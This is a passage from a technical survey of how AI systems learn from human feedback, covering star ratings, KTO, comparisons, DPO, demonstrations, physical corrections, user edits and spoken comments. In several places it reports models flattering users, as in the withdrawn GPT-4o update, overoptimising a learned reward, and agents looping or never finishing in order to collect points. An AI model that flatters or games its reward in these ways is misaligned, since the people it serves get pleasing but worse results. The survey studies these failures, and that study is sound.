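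COACH can also avoid a failure in TAMER, where rewarding a behavior can make the robot abandon it. MacGlashan and colleagues trained a robot to stay still near a ball by giving it many quick rewards, and to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but when they gave it a single reward for this, it drove off. TAMER had learned to predict a large amount of reward for staying still, so one small reward lowered that prediction below the one for driving. Under COACH, any reward for staying still strengthens that behavior.

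COACH learned all five behaviours tested, each in under two minutes, while TAMER learned three. The test favoured COACH, since the teacher was one of the researchers and used techniques that suit it. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a modified COACH converges whether feedback represents reward, the desired policy or advantage. In a simulated grid, TAMER struggled with reward feedback and had some difficulty with advantage feedback, although the paper notes that TAMER did well with advantage feedback in other experiments.

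### Thumbs up and down for language models

A language model usually gets one rating for a whole answer, with no step-by-step feedback within it. Users click a thumb under a single answer and rarely rate a second answer to the same request, so their ratings rarely come in pairs that can be compared. *KTO* (2024), by Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which can learn from these unpaired ratings without a separate reward model.

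KTO starts by measuring how much more likely the model has become to give answer y to request x than it was before training:

r = log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

Here π is the current model and π₀ is the original. It compares r with a reference point z, an estimate of how far the model's answers have drifted from the original on average. Leaving out some adjustable constants, the losses are

- thumbs up: 1 − σ(r − z)
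- thumbs down: 1 − σ(z − r)

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose z is 0.2 and the assistant is now twice as likely to write summary A as before, so r is 0.69. A thumbs-up for A gives a loss of 0.38, which falls to 0.13 if A becomes eight times as likely. If C is also twice as likely as before and gets a thumbs-down, the loss is 0.62. Halving C's original probability reduces that to 0.29.

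Because σ flattens out at both ends, answers the model already handles well have little influence on training, and so do answers it gets extremely wrong. This offers some protection against accidental clicks, but the model may also learn little from correct ratings that are hard to fit. Developers can weight the two losses differently when thumbs-up ratings are much more common than thumbs-down ratings, or the reverse.

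Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or beat direct preference optimisation, a standard method that needs pairs of responses, on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. For much of that work, they used existing comparisons, treating the preferred response as a thumbs up and the other as a thumbs down. Real ratings are messier because they come only from users who chose to click. They also reflect what pleased the user, and training on them was one suspected cause of the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

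### Noise, different scales and changing standards

*Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* was an early test of how much noise a language system can tolerate. Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017) had a system translate a sentence, receive one score and adjust. They computed the score by comparing the translation with a human one. To imitate real raters, they then made the score coarser, added random variation, and skewed it to be harsh or generous. The system still improved. This was encouraging for star ratings, but the simulated raters didn't favor any particular kind of mistake. A real rater who prefers fluent translations to accurate ones errs consistently in the same direction, so collecting more of that rater's scores won't average the errors out.

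*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* shows that when rating errors are random, the ranking loss fits the average rating an output would receive. Training with this loss can therefore recover the right order of outputs even if individual ratings are often wrong, as long as better outputs get higher ratings on average.

Pooling ratings from several teachers can break that condition. Suppose a lenient teacher gives summary C three stars and a strict one gives B two. Both prefer B, but a model trained on the pooled stars learns that C is better. A common correction is to subtract each teacher's average rating and divide by the spread of their ratings. This works if the teachers saw outputs of similar quality, but if the strict teacher received worse summaries, the correction erases a real difference in quality. In the robot study, participants chose their own scales and used from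 four to 12 levels, and the researchers avoided the problem by training a separate reward model for each person. A finer scale doesn't guarantee finer judgements. Ho and colleagues gave people a continuous slider with five labelled points, and 79% of responses landed on or very near a label.

A single teacher's standards can also change over time. In another of Ho and colleagues' experiments, a dog learned the route and then kept walking it correctly. By the twelfth simulated day, average feedback for the steps before the house had dropped to 0.43, where 0.5 was verbal praise and 1 was a treat. Plain regression on all twelve days would treat the later, lower ratings as evidence that the steps had become less valuable. TAMER partly adapts by weighting recent feedback more heavily, and COACH assumes that praise will fade as a behaviour becomes normal. When people rate finished outputs such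 as summaries, a designer can occasionally resubmit an old one to check whether its rating has changed.

Ties are a smaller problem, but the losses treat them differently. If two summaries both get four stars, regression pulls their predicted rewards together, and the band loss pulls both towards the middle of the band. The ranking loss lets their rewards differ. This seems safer, since annotators in *HelpSteer2-Preference* often preferred one of two answers they had rated equally. But the ranking loss has a drawback when ratings are unevenly spread. Some participants in the robot study put only one clip in a level. Because the method draws a clip from every level at each step, a single careless rating there can affect all of training.

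## Learning from comparisons and rankings

Comparisons avoid some of the problems with star ratings, because a lenient teacher and a strict one can agree that summary A is better than summary B even if they would rate them differently. But the agent learns only which summary the teacher chose, without a score or a reason. OpenAI used comparisons to train ChatGPT, and the methods for learning from them are the most developed in the field.

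### The standard procedure

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual steps for a language model:

1. Developers fine-tune a model on examples of good answers. This gives them a starting model, π₀.
2. The model writes two answers to each request, and a teacher picks the better one.
3. The developers fit a reward model r̂ to these choices. It is often a copy of the starting model with an extra layer that outputs a single number.
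4. They use reinforcement learning to train a policy π that scores well on r̂, with a penalty for moving away from π₀.

In the last step, the policy's reward for writing answer y to request x is

r̂(x, y) − τ log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

The logarithm is KTO's measure of how much likelier an answer has become. Its average over the policy's own answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The constant τ sets the price of moving. (Papers usually call it β, but it isn't the rationality parameter.)

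The penalty is there because the reward model is reliable only for answers like those the teachers saw. A policy that moves far away may find answers that score well but are bad, which is called overoptimisation. The penalty also stops the policy from giving the same high-scoring answer every time. The policy that does best under this reward is

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r̂(x, y)/τ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the starting model writes summaries A, B and C equally often, and the reward model has learned the teacher's true values of 3, 2.5 and 0.5:

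| τ | Chance of writing A | Chance of writing B | Chance of writing C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| 1 | 59% | 36% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 1% | Almost 0% |

A small τ gives the teacher more of what the reward model favours, which is good only if the reward model is right.

### From a choice to a loss

The third step uses the Bradley-Terry model, which is the two-option choice formula with the rationality parameter set to 1. If the teacher picked answer w and rejected answer l, the reward model gave that choice the probability σ(r̂(w) − r̂(l)), with σ defined as for KTO. Training should make the choices the teacher actually made as probable as possible. Multiplying thousands of probabilities is awkward, so developers add up their negative logarithms instead. The loss for one comparison is

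L = −log σ(r̂(w) − r̂(l))

Suppose the assistant's reward model starts with a weight of 1 on accuracy and 1 on brevity. It gives A a reward of 1 and B a reward of 1.5, so it predicts a 38% chance that the teacher will pick A. The teacher picks A, so the loss is 0.97.

To reduce the loss, training moves the weights by

step size × (1 − 0.38) × (features of A − features of B)

A scores 0.5 higher than B on accuracy and 1 lower on brevity. With a step size of 1, the accuracy weight rises by 0.31 to 1.31, and the brevity weight falls by 0.62 to 0.38. The predicted probability that the teacher picks A is now 57%, and the loss is 0.56. If that probability had been 95% before the update, the weights would have moved less than a tenth as far.

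If the assistant trained on this one click forever, the gap between A and B would keep growing, because a larger gap always lowers the loss. Contradictory clicks prevent this. If the teacher picks A 62 times out of 100 and B the other 38, the loss is lowest when the gap is 0.5, the true value.

### Rankings

The Plackett-Luce model extends the formula to rankings by treating a ranking as a series of choices. The teacher picks the best of all the outputs, then the best of those left, and so on. For three summaries,

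P(A, then B, then C) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B) + e^r(C)) × e^r(B) / (e^r(B) + e^r(C))

With the teacher's true values, this probability is 0.59 × 0.88, or 52%. A teacher who fits the model perfectly would therefore get the order wrong almost half the time, mostly by swapping A and B. The loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability.

A developer can also split the ranking into three comparisons (A over B, A over C, B over C) and use the Bradley-Terry loss on each. This is simpler, but it treats the three results as independent. If the teacher misread summary C, that one mistake could count twice, in A over C and in B over C.

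### From backflips to chatbots

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought this approach to deep learning. Earlier systems had learned from comparisons, but mostly in small problems or with hand-chosen features. In the 2017 work, people chose between pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and took three to five seconds per choice. One neural network learned to predict the choices, and another learned to act to maximise the predicted reward.

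| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 per task | Nearly matched agents trained on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Substantial learning in most games, but the agent never beat the first level of Q*bert |
| Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900 | The robot learned to flip and land upright repeatedly |

The backflip is the best demonstration of what comparisons offer, because a backflip is easy to recognise but hard to write a reward function for. Teaching it took less than an hour of human time. The evidence has some limits, since each task had only one run with real human feedback, and the researchers supplied that feedback for the backflip and two of the robotics tasks.

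These agents began with random behaviour, so there was no starting model worth keeping them close to. Christiano and colleagues instead kept collecting comparisons as the agent changed. When they collected all the comparisons at the beginning, the agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so its rallies never ended. They also adjusted the choice formula to assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, so that no single answer counted as near-certain evidence.

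By 2020, researchers had also used human comparisons to fine-tune language models for particular tasks, such as writing summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) extended the method to a broad range of written instructions. OpenAI's researchers asked people to compare answers to users' requests, then used the comparisons to fine-tune GPT-3. The resulting model, InstructGPT, followed explicit constraints in instructions more reliably than GPT-3.

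### Direct preference optimisation

The full procedure involves training at least two large networks and generating new answers throughout reinforcement learning, which Rafailov and colleagues describe as complex and often unstable. Their alternative, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It starts from the formula for the best policy above. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of that policy:

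r(x, y) = τ log(π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + τ log Z(x)

Z(x) is the hard part, since computing it would mean adding up over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry loss needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same request. Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels, leaving

L = −log σ(τ log(π(w | x) / π₀(w | x)) − τ log(π(l | x) / π₀(l | x)))

A developer can minimise this loss with ordinary training. Suppose τ is 1 and the teacher picks A over B. Before training, both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If the assistant becomes twice as likely to write A and half as likely to write B, the loss falls to 0.22.

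The loss depends only on the ratio between the two changes. It would also fall to 0.22 if A became half as likely and B an eighth as likely, so training can lower the loss while making the assistant less likely to write the preferred summary. The lost probability then goes to other answers, which the teacher may never have seen.

DPO needs no reward model, reinforcement learning or sampling of answers during training. It still assumes that the Bradley-Terry model describes how people choose, and it works best when the compared answers came from the starting model. When they didn't, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on the preferred answers and used it as the starting model, π₀.

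GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for the full procedure's summaries. When human judges compared the two methods directly, they preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither system had trained on, the win rates against human-written summaries were 36% for DPO and 26% for the full procedure. The largest models in these tests had 6 billion parameters, so the results don't show which method is better for much bigger ones.

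### How developers use comparisons now

DPO's release set off what RLHF Book's *Lecture 6* calls a fierce debate over whether reinforcement learning was still needed. Both approaches are still in use. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, still describes the reward-model procedure as standard. *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, credits DPO with better instruction-following in both Arabic and English.

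One reason to prefer reinforcement learning is that the model gets feedback on its own current answers. Ordinary DPO uses a fixed set of comparisons, which may contain mistakes the model no longer makes and miss new ones. *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses reinforcement learning for this reason. *T-pro 2.0* (2025), a report on a Russian language model, describes a compromise in which the model writes 16 answers to each request, a reward model scores them, and DPO trains on the best and worst.

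DPO also needs careful tuning. *Olmo 3* (2025) used 150,000 to 260,000 pairs per model and found that performance rose to a peak and then fell, with the peak depending on the task. In *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), plain DPO lowered the model's accuracy on benchmarks. The developers fixed this by switching off a mechanism that spreads work evenly across parts of the network.

Many of the comparisons in these recipes no longer come from people. The Instella developers paired reasoning from a 32-billion-parameter model with reasoning from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, and treated the larger model's as preferred. The Rufus-Air developers took requests from a public collection of human preferences, but scored the answers with an existing reward model instead of using those preferences. *RightDiff* (2026) trains a reward model to write out its judgement, using 55,000 comparisons generated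 by another language model. This approach is cheap and can improve general quality. But it reflects what people want only through what earlier models learned about them, so it offers little help to a teacher with unusual tastes.

### What comparisons leave out

Adding 10 to the reward of every summary changes no choice probability, because the formula uses only the differences between rewards. The assistant can therefore learn that A is better than B without learning whether either is good enough to send. This does no harm when an agent chooses among complete answers to one request, because the added constant doesn't change the best policy, as Rafailov and colleagues prove.

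A learned reward that is off by a constant can do harm in tasks that the agent can end early. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent that loses one point per step until it reaches a goal. If the learned reward is two points too high at every step, the agent gains a point per step instead and earns more by never finishing. The standard model gives both reward functions the same choice probabilities when the clips are of equal length. Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by changing their tasks so that an agent couldn't end them early.

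When the teacher picks an answer that is both more accurate and longer, the assistant can't tell which quality they liked. It can separate the two only with other comparisons, such as one between a long accurate summary and a short accurate one. Length often causes this confusion. Rafailov and colleagues found that GPT-4 favoured longer, more repetitive summaries than people did unless it was asked to consider conciseness. The Rufus-Air developers subtracted a penalty for length from the learned reward.

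A click on A looks the same whether the teacher slightly prefers it or finds B unbearable, so the assistant can learn the strength of a preference only from how often the teacher chooses inconsistently. If the teacher picks A over B 62% of the time and A over C 92% of the time, the gaps in score must be 0.5 and 2.5, and only weights of 3 for accuracy and 1 for brevity produce those gaps. If the teacher never made mistakes, the assistant would learn only that accuracy matters more than twice as much as brevity.

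Perfect choices can therefore be less informative than noisy ones, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Their result requires the noise to have exactly the assumed form. Real inconsistency may instead come from tiredness or from pooling the choices of people who disagree. In those cases, a 62% split doesn't show that anyone's preference is weak.

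### Partial identifiability

Skalse and colleagues call a reward function partially identifiable when several reward functions fit the data equally well, however much data there is. This is harmless if they all lead to the same behaviour. More precisely, let f(R) be the unlimited data that a teacher with reward function R would produce, and let g(R) be what the developer wants to compute from R, such as the best policy. The data are sufficient if any two reward functions that give the same f(R) also give the same g(R).

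Suppose the teacher never makes a mistake and always ranks the summaries A, B, C. These two reward functions predict every choice correctly:

| Reward function | A | B | C | Half the time A, half the time C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher's | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.75 |
| An alternative | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.75 |

Both reward functions lead the assistant to pick A when it only has to choose the best summary. Suppose the assistant can no longer produce A on demand, but can either produce B reliably or use a tool that produces A half the time and C half the time. It should write B under the teacher's reward function and gamble on the tool under the alternative. Even unlimited error-free comparisons between finished summaries would not reveal this difference. The developer would have to ask the teacher about the gamble, or learn the strength of their preferences some other way.

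Noisy comparisons fix this problem, but others remain. Skalse and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and the assumed noise, comparisons between all possible stretches of behaviour determine the reward for everything that can happen in the training environment, but not for anything that can't. If a door was always locked during a robot's training, two reward functions could agree on every clip and still assign completely different rewards to going through the door.

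### What people compare when they watch a clip

The formulas so far assume that the teacher knows how much reward each option brings. For a finished summary that is reasonable, but a two-second clip of a robot stops before the task is over. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people compare partial return, the reward collected during the clip. Knox and colleagues argue that people compare regret, which is how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best ones available:

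regret = sum over the clip of [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)]

V*(s) is the most reward the agent could expect from situation s onwards, and Q*(s, a) is what it could expect if it took action a and then acted as well as possible. The difference between them is similar to the advantage in COACH, except that it compares the action with the best possible behaviour instead of the agent's usual behaviour.

Suppose an agent loses a point per step. In one clip it moves two steps towards its goal, and in the other it moves two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts that people will choose at random. The regrets are 0 and 4, so the regret model predicts that 98% of people will pick the clip in which the agent moves towards the goal. The models also treat luck differently. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins has a high partial return, but buying the ticket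 still adds to regret because it was a bad decision.

Knox and colleagues tested the two models with online workers, who first learned the rules of a game about a delivery van. The van lost points for each move, could pick up coins, and earned 50 points for reaching its destination or lost 50 for hitting a sheep. Across 1,812 choices from 50 people, the regret model described the choices better than the partial-return model, but neither did very well. The models' average loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for partial return, compared with 0.69 for guessing. This means they typically gave people's actual choices a probability of about 57% and 54%.

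With about 90 choices or fewer, the regret model produced near-optimal driving more often than the partial-return model, but both always produced it with about 180 or more. However, the researchers had selected some of the clips to help the partial-return model, and without those clips it performed worse than driving at random.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, object that the regret model works only if the teacher understands the environment. For example, a teacher might want a robot to reach treasure on the right of a map, but wrongly believe that a robot leaving by the left edge reappears on the right. The teacher would then prefer clips in which the robot goes left. An agent that knows the map and assumes the teacher does too will conclude that the teacher likes the left edge.

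Their alternative is the bootstrapped return, which adds the teacher's own estimate of what will follow to the reward collected in the clip. The agent learns that estimate separately from the reward, so a false belief about the map doesn't distort what it learns about the teacher's wishes. They support this with a proof and computational experiments. *SP3O* (2026) offers another intermediate model, which accounts for what happens after the clip but requires less knowledge of the environment than regret does.

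*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) explains why assuming that people choose by partial return has worked so well, even if they don't. An algorithm that wrongly assumes this learns how good each action is compared with the best one, and then treats that value as a reward. If it learns these values perfectly, the best action in every situation scores zero and all others score less, so maximising the total still leads to the right behaviour. Errors can make some actions score above zero, and the agent may then repeat a loop of actions to keep collecting points, much like the agents that maximised praise.

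Developers can also change how people choose. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught people to compare clips by partial return or by regret. When these people compared clips from the same game, their choices moved significantly towards the model they had learned. In a new game, only the partial-return training had a significant effect, perhaps because calculating regret was tiring. Changing the question was easier but had a smaller effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved choices towards partial return, but asking about "better decision-making" did not move them significantly towards regret. Each of these groups had only nine or ten people.

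The dispute matters less for most language models, because teachers usually compare complete answers, with no later steps to consider. It would matter for an assistant that learns from single turns in a longer conversation. For example, an assistant asked to summarize a document might first ask which parts the teacher cares about. A teacher who judges only immediate results would prefer a mediocre summary to this useful question, because the question provides no summary.

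## Learning from demonstrations, corrections and edits

A comparison only lets the teacher choose between outputs the agent has produced. If the agent's summaries are all poor, the teacher can pick the least bad one but can't show what a good one looks like. A demonstration lets them show this, and a correction or an edit lets them show part of it.

### Copying the teacher

The simplest way to use a demonstration is to copy it, which researchers call behavioural cloning. The agent records each situation s the teacher was in and the action a they took, then trains a policy to make those actions likely by minimising the loss −log π(a | s). Fine-tuning a language model on good answers works the same way, with the text so far as the situation and the next word as the action.

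Demonstrations cover only the situations the teacher encountered. Suppose a robot learns to carry a coffee mug along a 100-step path by copying a teacher who never left the path. At each step the robot has a 1% chance of straying, and once it strays, it can't get back because no demonstration showed it how. It has a 63% chance of straying at some point, and on average it spends 37 of the 100 steps off the path. On a 200-step path it spends an average of 114 steps off, about three times as many for twice the length. A language model can run into the same problem, because a teacher's accurate summaries never show how to continue after a false sentence.

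DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011, collects the missing examples:

1. Train a policy on the teacher's demonstrations.
2. Let the agent act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the teacher what they would do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and repeat from step 2.

The robot now has examples of how to return to the path. If it gets back in one step, it spends about one step in 100 off the path, or two in 200, so errors grow in proportion to the number of steps. These examples don't help with mistakes that nobody can undo, such as dropping the mug. The teacher also has to stay available while the agent makes mistakes, and say what they would do when they aren't in control, which can be awkward. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot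 Interaction* (2022) lists the 2011 work among methods that combine demonstrations with corrections.

### Inferring the reward behind a demonstration

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain the demonstration, and then plans with it. Jeon and colleagues treat a demonstration as a choice from all the trajectories the teacher could have produced. The choice formula then gives demonstration d the probability

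P(d) = exp(β r(d)) / (the sum of exp(β r(ξ)) over every possible trajectory ξ)

and the agent favours reward functions that make this probability high. The sum is usually far too long to compute, so most methods approximate it.

Suppose the teacher carries the mug around a laptop. If somebody then moves the laptop, a robot that copies the path may carry coffee over it. A robot that infers "keep the mug away from the laptop" can plan a new route. But if the laptop was always on the right of the table, the demonstrations fit "keep left" equally well. The robot could distinguish the two rules from one demonstration with the laptop moved, but not from more demonstrations of the same scene. The teaching method in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* therefore chooses informative environments first and then the feedback to give in each. In new environments,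 the resulting rewards led to better behaviour than rewards taught with the same amount of feedback spread uniformly.

The same paper found that, with only five pieces of feedback of each kind, demonstrations ruled out more reward functions than comparisons, corrections or emergency stops did.

The agent has to guess which other trajectories the teacher could have chosen, though, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead it to infer the wrong reward. A busy teacher might write a long summary because shortening it would take another hour. An agent that assumes a short one would have been just as easy to write will conclude that the teacher doesn't care about brevity.

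### Learning from a push

When a robot already does most of a task correctly, fixing the wrong part can be easier than demonstrating the whole task. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot arm that carries a mug too high above a table. A person pushes the arm down. Under impedance control, a common way to make robots safe to touch, the arm yields like a spring and returns to its planned path when the person lets go, so the person has to keep pushing until the task is over.

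Bajcsy and colleagues instead use the push as evidence about the reward function, which they model as a weighted sum of features:

1. The robot plans the best path under its current weights.
2. The person pushes. The robot extends the push into a smooth bend in the path and treats the bent path as the one the person wanted.
3. It changes the weights: new weights = old weights + α × (features of the bent path − features of the planned path).
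4. It plans again with the new weights and carries on with the task.

If the planned path scores 0.2 for closeness to the table and the bent path scores 0.6, a step size α of 0.5 raises the weight on closeness by 0.2. This is the same update as for a comparison, but without the factor that shrinks the step when the agent had already predicted the teacher's choice.

Ten people tested both kinds of robot on three tasks: keeping a cup upright, keeping it low and keeping it away from a laptop. Participants applied significantly less force to the learning robot and spent less time touching it, and its movements were closer to the intended ones. They rated its understanding of what they wanted at 5.1 out of 7, compared with 1.7 for the other robot, but didn't find it more predictable. The test was fairly easy for the learning robot, because the researchers had given it the relevant features and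 had shown participants the path to teach. All ten participants had technical backgrounds.

A robot could also follow the bent path without changing its weights. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, compared the two approaches in simulation. The learning robot avoided the laptop by itself after four pushes, while the one that only bent its path needed more pushes and more effort from the simulated person. The second robot keeps the new shape of the path but doesn't learn the reason for it, whereas a robot that has learned to stay close to one table will also stay close to the next.

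A push can also teach something the person didn't intend. Pushing the mug down may tilt it, and the update above would then change the weight on tilt as well. Losey and colleagues therefore update only the feature that changed most. With a simulated person who made noisy corrections, this cut the average number of time steps with a correction from 5.24 to 3.56. In a study with 12 people, it gave more accurate weights when both the cup's angle and its height needed correcting. When only the height needed correcting, the overall weights were no more accurate, and the robot learned the height better by updating every feature at once. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) instead interprets several pushes together, since people's corrections are often connected.

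### What an edit might mean

An edit to a text is also a correction, and people edit for their own benefit, without anyone asking for feedback. Suppose the teacher deletes two paragraphs about research methods from summary A. The new version, A′, scores 0.9 for accuracy, because it has lost a caveat, and 0.5 for brevity. The teacher values A′ at 3.2 and A at 3.

If the teacher makes no mistakes, preferring A′ to A shows that accuracy matters less than five times as much as brevity. The earlier choice of A over B showed that accuracy matters more than twice as much, so the ratio is between two and five. The true ratio is three.

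That calculation assumes that accuracy and brevity are all the teacher cares about. Without that assumption, the edit has several possible readings:

- The teacher wants shorter summaries.
- The teacher isn't interested in methods.
- Those two paragraphs were repetitive or badly written.
- This summary is for a reader who doesn't need the methods.
- The teacher wanted more changes but stopped when the summary was good enough.

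Later edits can help separate these readings. If the assistant's next summary is short and includes the methods, and the teacher leaves it unchanged, the first reading becomes more likely than the second.

The last reading is a real possibility. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to edit a language model's drafts of personal texts such as wedding vows and apologies. Editing moved the drafts towards each person's own style, but by an automatic measure they were still closer to the model's style than to what the same people wrote unaided. A model trained to copy such edits would partly be learning from its own output. However, participants felt that the edited drafts represented their style, so they may not have wanted anything different.

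### Turning edits into a written preference

Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, introduced PRELUDE, a framework in which an agent uses past edits to infer a description of what the user wants, such as "bullet points, brief". The user can read this description and change it, and the model itself needs no further training. Their algorithm for doing this, CIPHER, works as follows:

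1. It finds the past documents most similar to the new one, along with the preference it inferred for each.
2. A language model combines those preferences into one description and writes a draft to match.
3. The user edits the draft.
4. If the edit is very small, CIPHER stores the description it used. Otherwise, it asks the language model what preference would explain the edit and stores the answer.

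Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER with GPT-4 playing the user. The simulated user had a different hidden preference for each type of document, and the agent wasn't told the types. The table shows how many tokens the user inserted, deleted or replaced over 200 documents, for the best version of each method on each task.

| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
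| One inferred preference for all documents | 57,915 | 24,562 |
| Similar past edits shown as examples | 38,560 | 30,949 |
| CIPHER | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| True preference given to the agent | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. Applying one preference to every summary was worse than not learning at all, so working out where a preference applies was as important as inferring it. CIPHER's output still needed about five times as much editing as output from an agent that had the true preference.

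The evidence from real people is weaker. Seven evaluators preferred CIPHER's summaries to those of the example-based method in 11 of 15 pairs. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) tested simpler methods, without the search for similar documents, on a simulated user and 30 people. The simulated user needed to make fewer changes after a single example. With people, showing past edits as examples brought no significant improvement. Keeping a running list of preferences brought a significant improvement, but only eight people tested it and they mostly just cut sentences, so Gröner and Chiou don't trust the result.

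One inferred preference in that study was that the user had "shortened the summary significantly". It didn't give the length before or after the edit, and later summaries didn't get shorter. For summaries aimed at children, the simulated user's edited versions averaged 157 tokens, while people's averaged 88. People's ratings of the drafts were only weakly related to how much they edited them. Someone may leave a draft unedited because it is excellent or because they are tired.

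### Training a model on edits

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers can also use edits to fine-tune a model. They can train the model to copy A′, treat A′ as the winner of a comparison with A, or use the size of the edit as a penalty to reduce through reinforcement learning. Copying A′ makes sense if it is close to what the teacher wants, while the comparison requires only that A′ is better than A.

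Misra and colleagues tested the first two options and a combination of them, again with language models as users. Some users made thorough edits that covered all their preferences, and others fixed only a few things at a time. The table shows how much a thorough user then had to edit the trained models' summaries, as a fraction of the draft's length.

| Training method | Trained on thorough edits | Trained on partial edits |
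|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Copying the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Preferring the edited text to the draft (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 |
| Both losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 |

Copying partial edits barely helped, as the theory predicted. Combining the losses worked best for summaries, but for emails DPO alone was slightly better after thorough edits and much better after partial ones. A developer who doesn't know how thoroughly users will edit can train several models and, during use, shift towards the one whose drafts need the least editing. In these tests that approach was never far from the best, but its worst result was only about as good as the combined loss's.

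### When the teacher is trying to teach

People may act differently when they know an agent is learning from them. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) distinguishes a literal teacher, who just does the task well, from an instructive one, who chooses actions that make the goal clear. In the paper's example, a robot that is allowed on the pavement has to learn whether it may also walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal teacher walks on both equally often, while an instructive teacher always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed.

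Suppose the robot starts at even odds on whether grass is allowed, then sees the teacher take the pavement. If it assumes a literal teacher, its estimate of the chance that grass is allowed falls to 0.5 / (0.5 + 1), or one in three. If it assumes an instructive teacher, the estimate falls to zero. A robot that wrongly assumes an instructive teacher therefore becomes certain on weak evidence, while one that wrongly assumes a literal teacher is less confident than it should be, but its best guess is still right.

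Milli and Dragan prove that, on average, reading a literal teacher as instructive is never better than the opposite mistake, and can be worse. The proof has three steps:

1. A literal robot does at least as well with an instructive teacher as with a literal one, because the instructive teacher adapts to it.
2. With a literal teacher, a literal robot does at least as well as any other robot, because it interprets that teacher correctly.
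3. So a literal robot with an instructive teacher does at least as well as an instructive-minded robot with a literal teacher.

The first step assumes that people who try to teach don't make things worse. Milli and Dragan checked the result on data from 60 people who moved through a grid and lost points on tiles of certain colours. Some knew that another person would learn from their route and that they would earn a bonus for that person's score. In both groups, the robot that assumed literal teachers inferred the penalties at least as accurately as the robot that assumed people were trying to teach, even though one group was.

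Part of the reason is that people who try to teach don't all do it the way the instructive model predicts. That model described only 70% of them better than the literal model did. In simulations, this mixture lowered accuracy to 90% for the robot using the instructive model and hardly affected the robot using the literal one, which explains some but not all of the gap. Giving the instructive robot a model that predicted people's routes better didn't improve its inferences. The literal reading is also the natural default for an assistant that learns from edits, since most people edit a summary so that they can use it.

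## Inferring goals from comments in natural language

An edit shows the assistant what the teacher changed but not why. A comment can give the reason, provided the assistant can work out what the words refer to and what they imply about the teacher's reward function. That depends partly on what kind of comment it is:

| Kind of comment | Example | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | "Good" | The whole summary the assistant just wrote |
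| Instruction | "Make it shorter" | Summaries the assistant could have written instead |
| Description of what matters | "I need the figures to be right" | A feature of summaries in general |
| Description of what the agent did | "You put the methods first" | The summary it just wrote, without judging it |

### From a sentence to a reward function

Sumers and colleagues built a system that learns from evaluations, instructions and descriptions of what matters, and lets teachers phrase them however they like. It splits each comment into the features it refers to, f, and its sentiment, s, a number for how positive or negative the words are. It then assumes that

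s = w · f + random noise

where w is the list of the teacher's weights. Finding the weights that best explain the sentiments is a regression, much like fitting star ratings, except that the comment determines which features get the credit. "Good job" credits the features of whatever the agent just did. "Top left would have been better" credits the features of the objects in the top left corner, and "yellow is bad" counts only against yellow.

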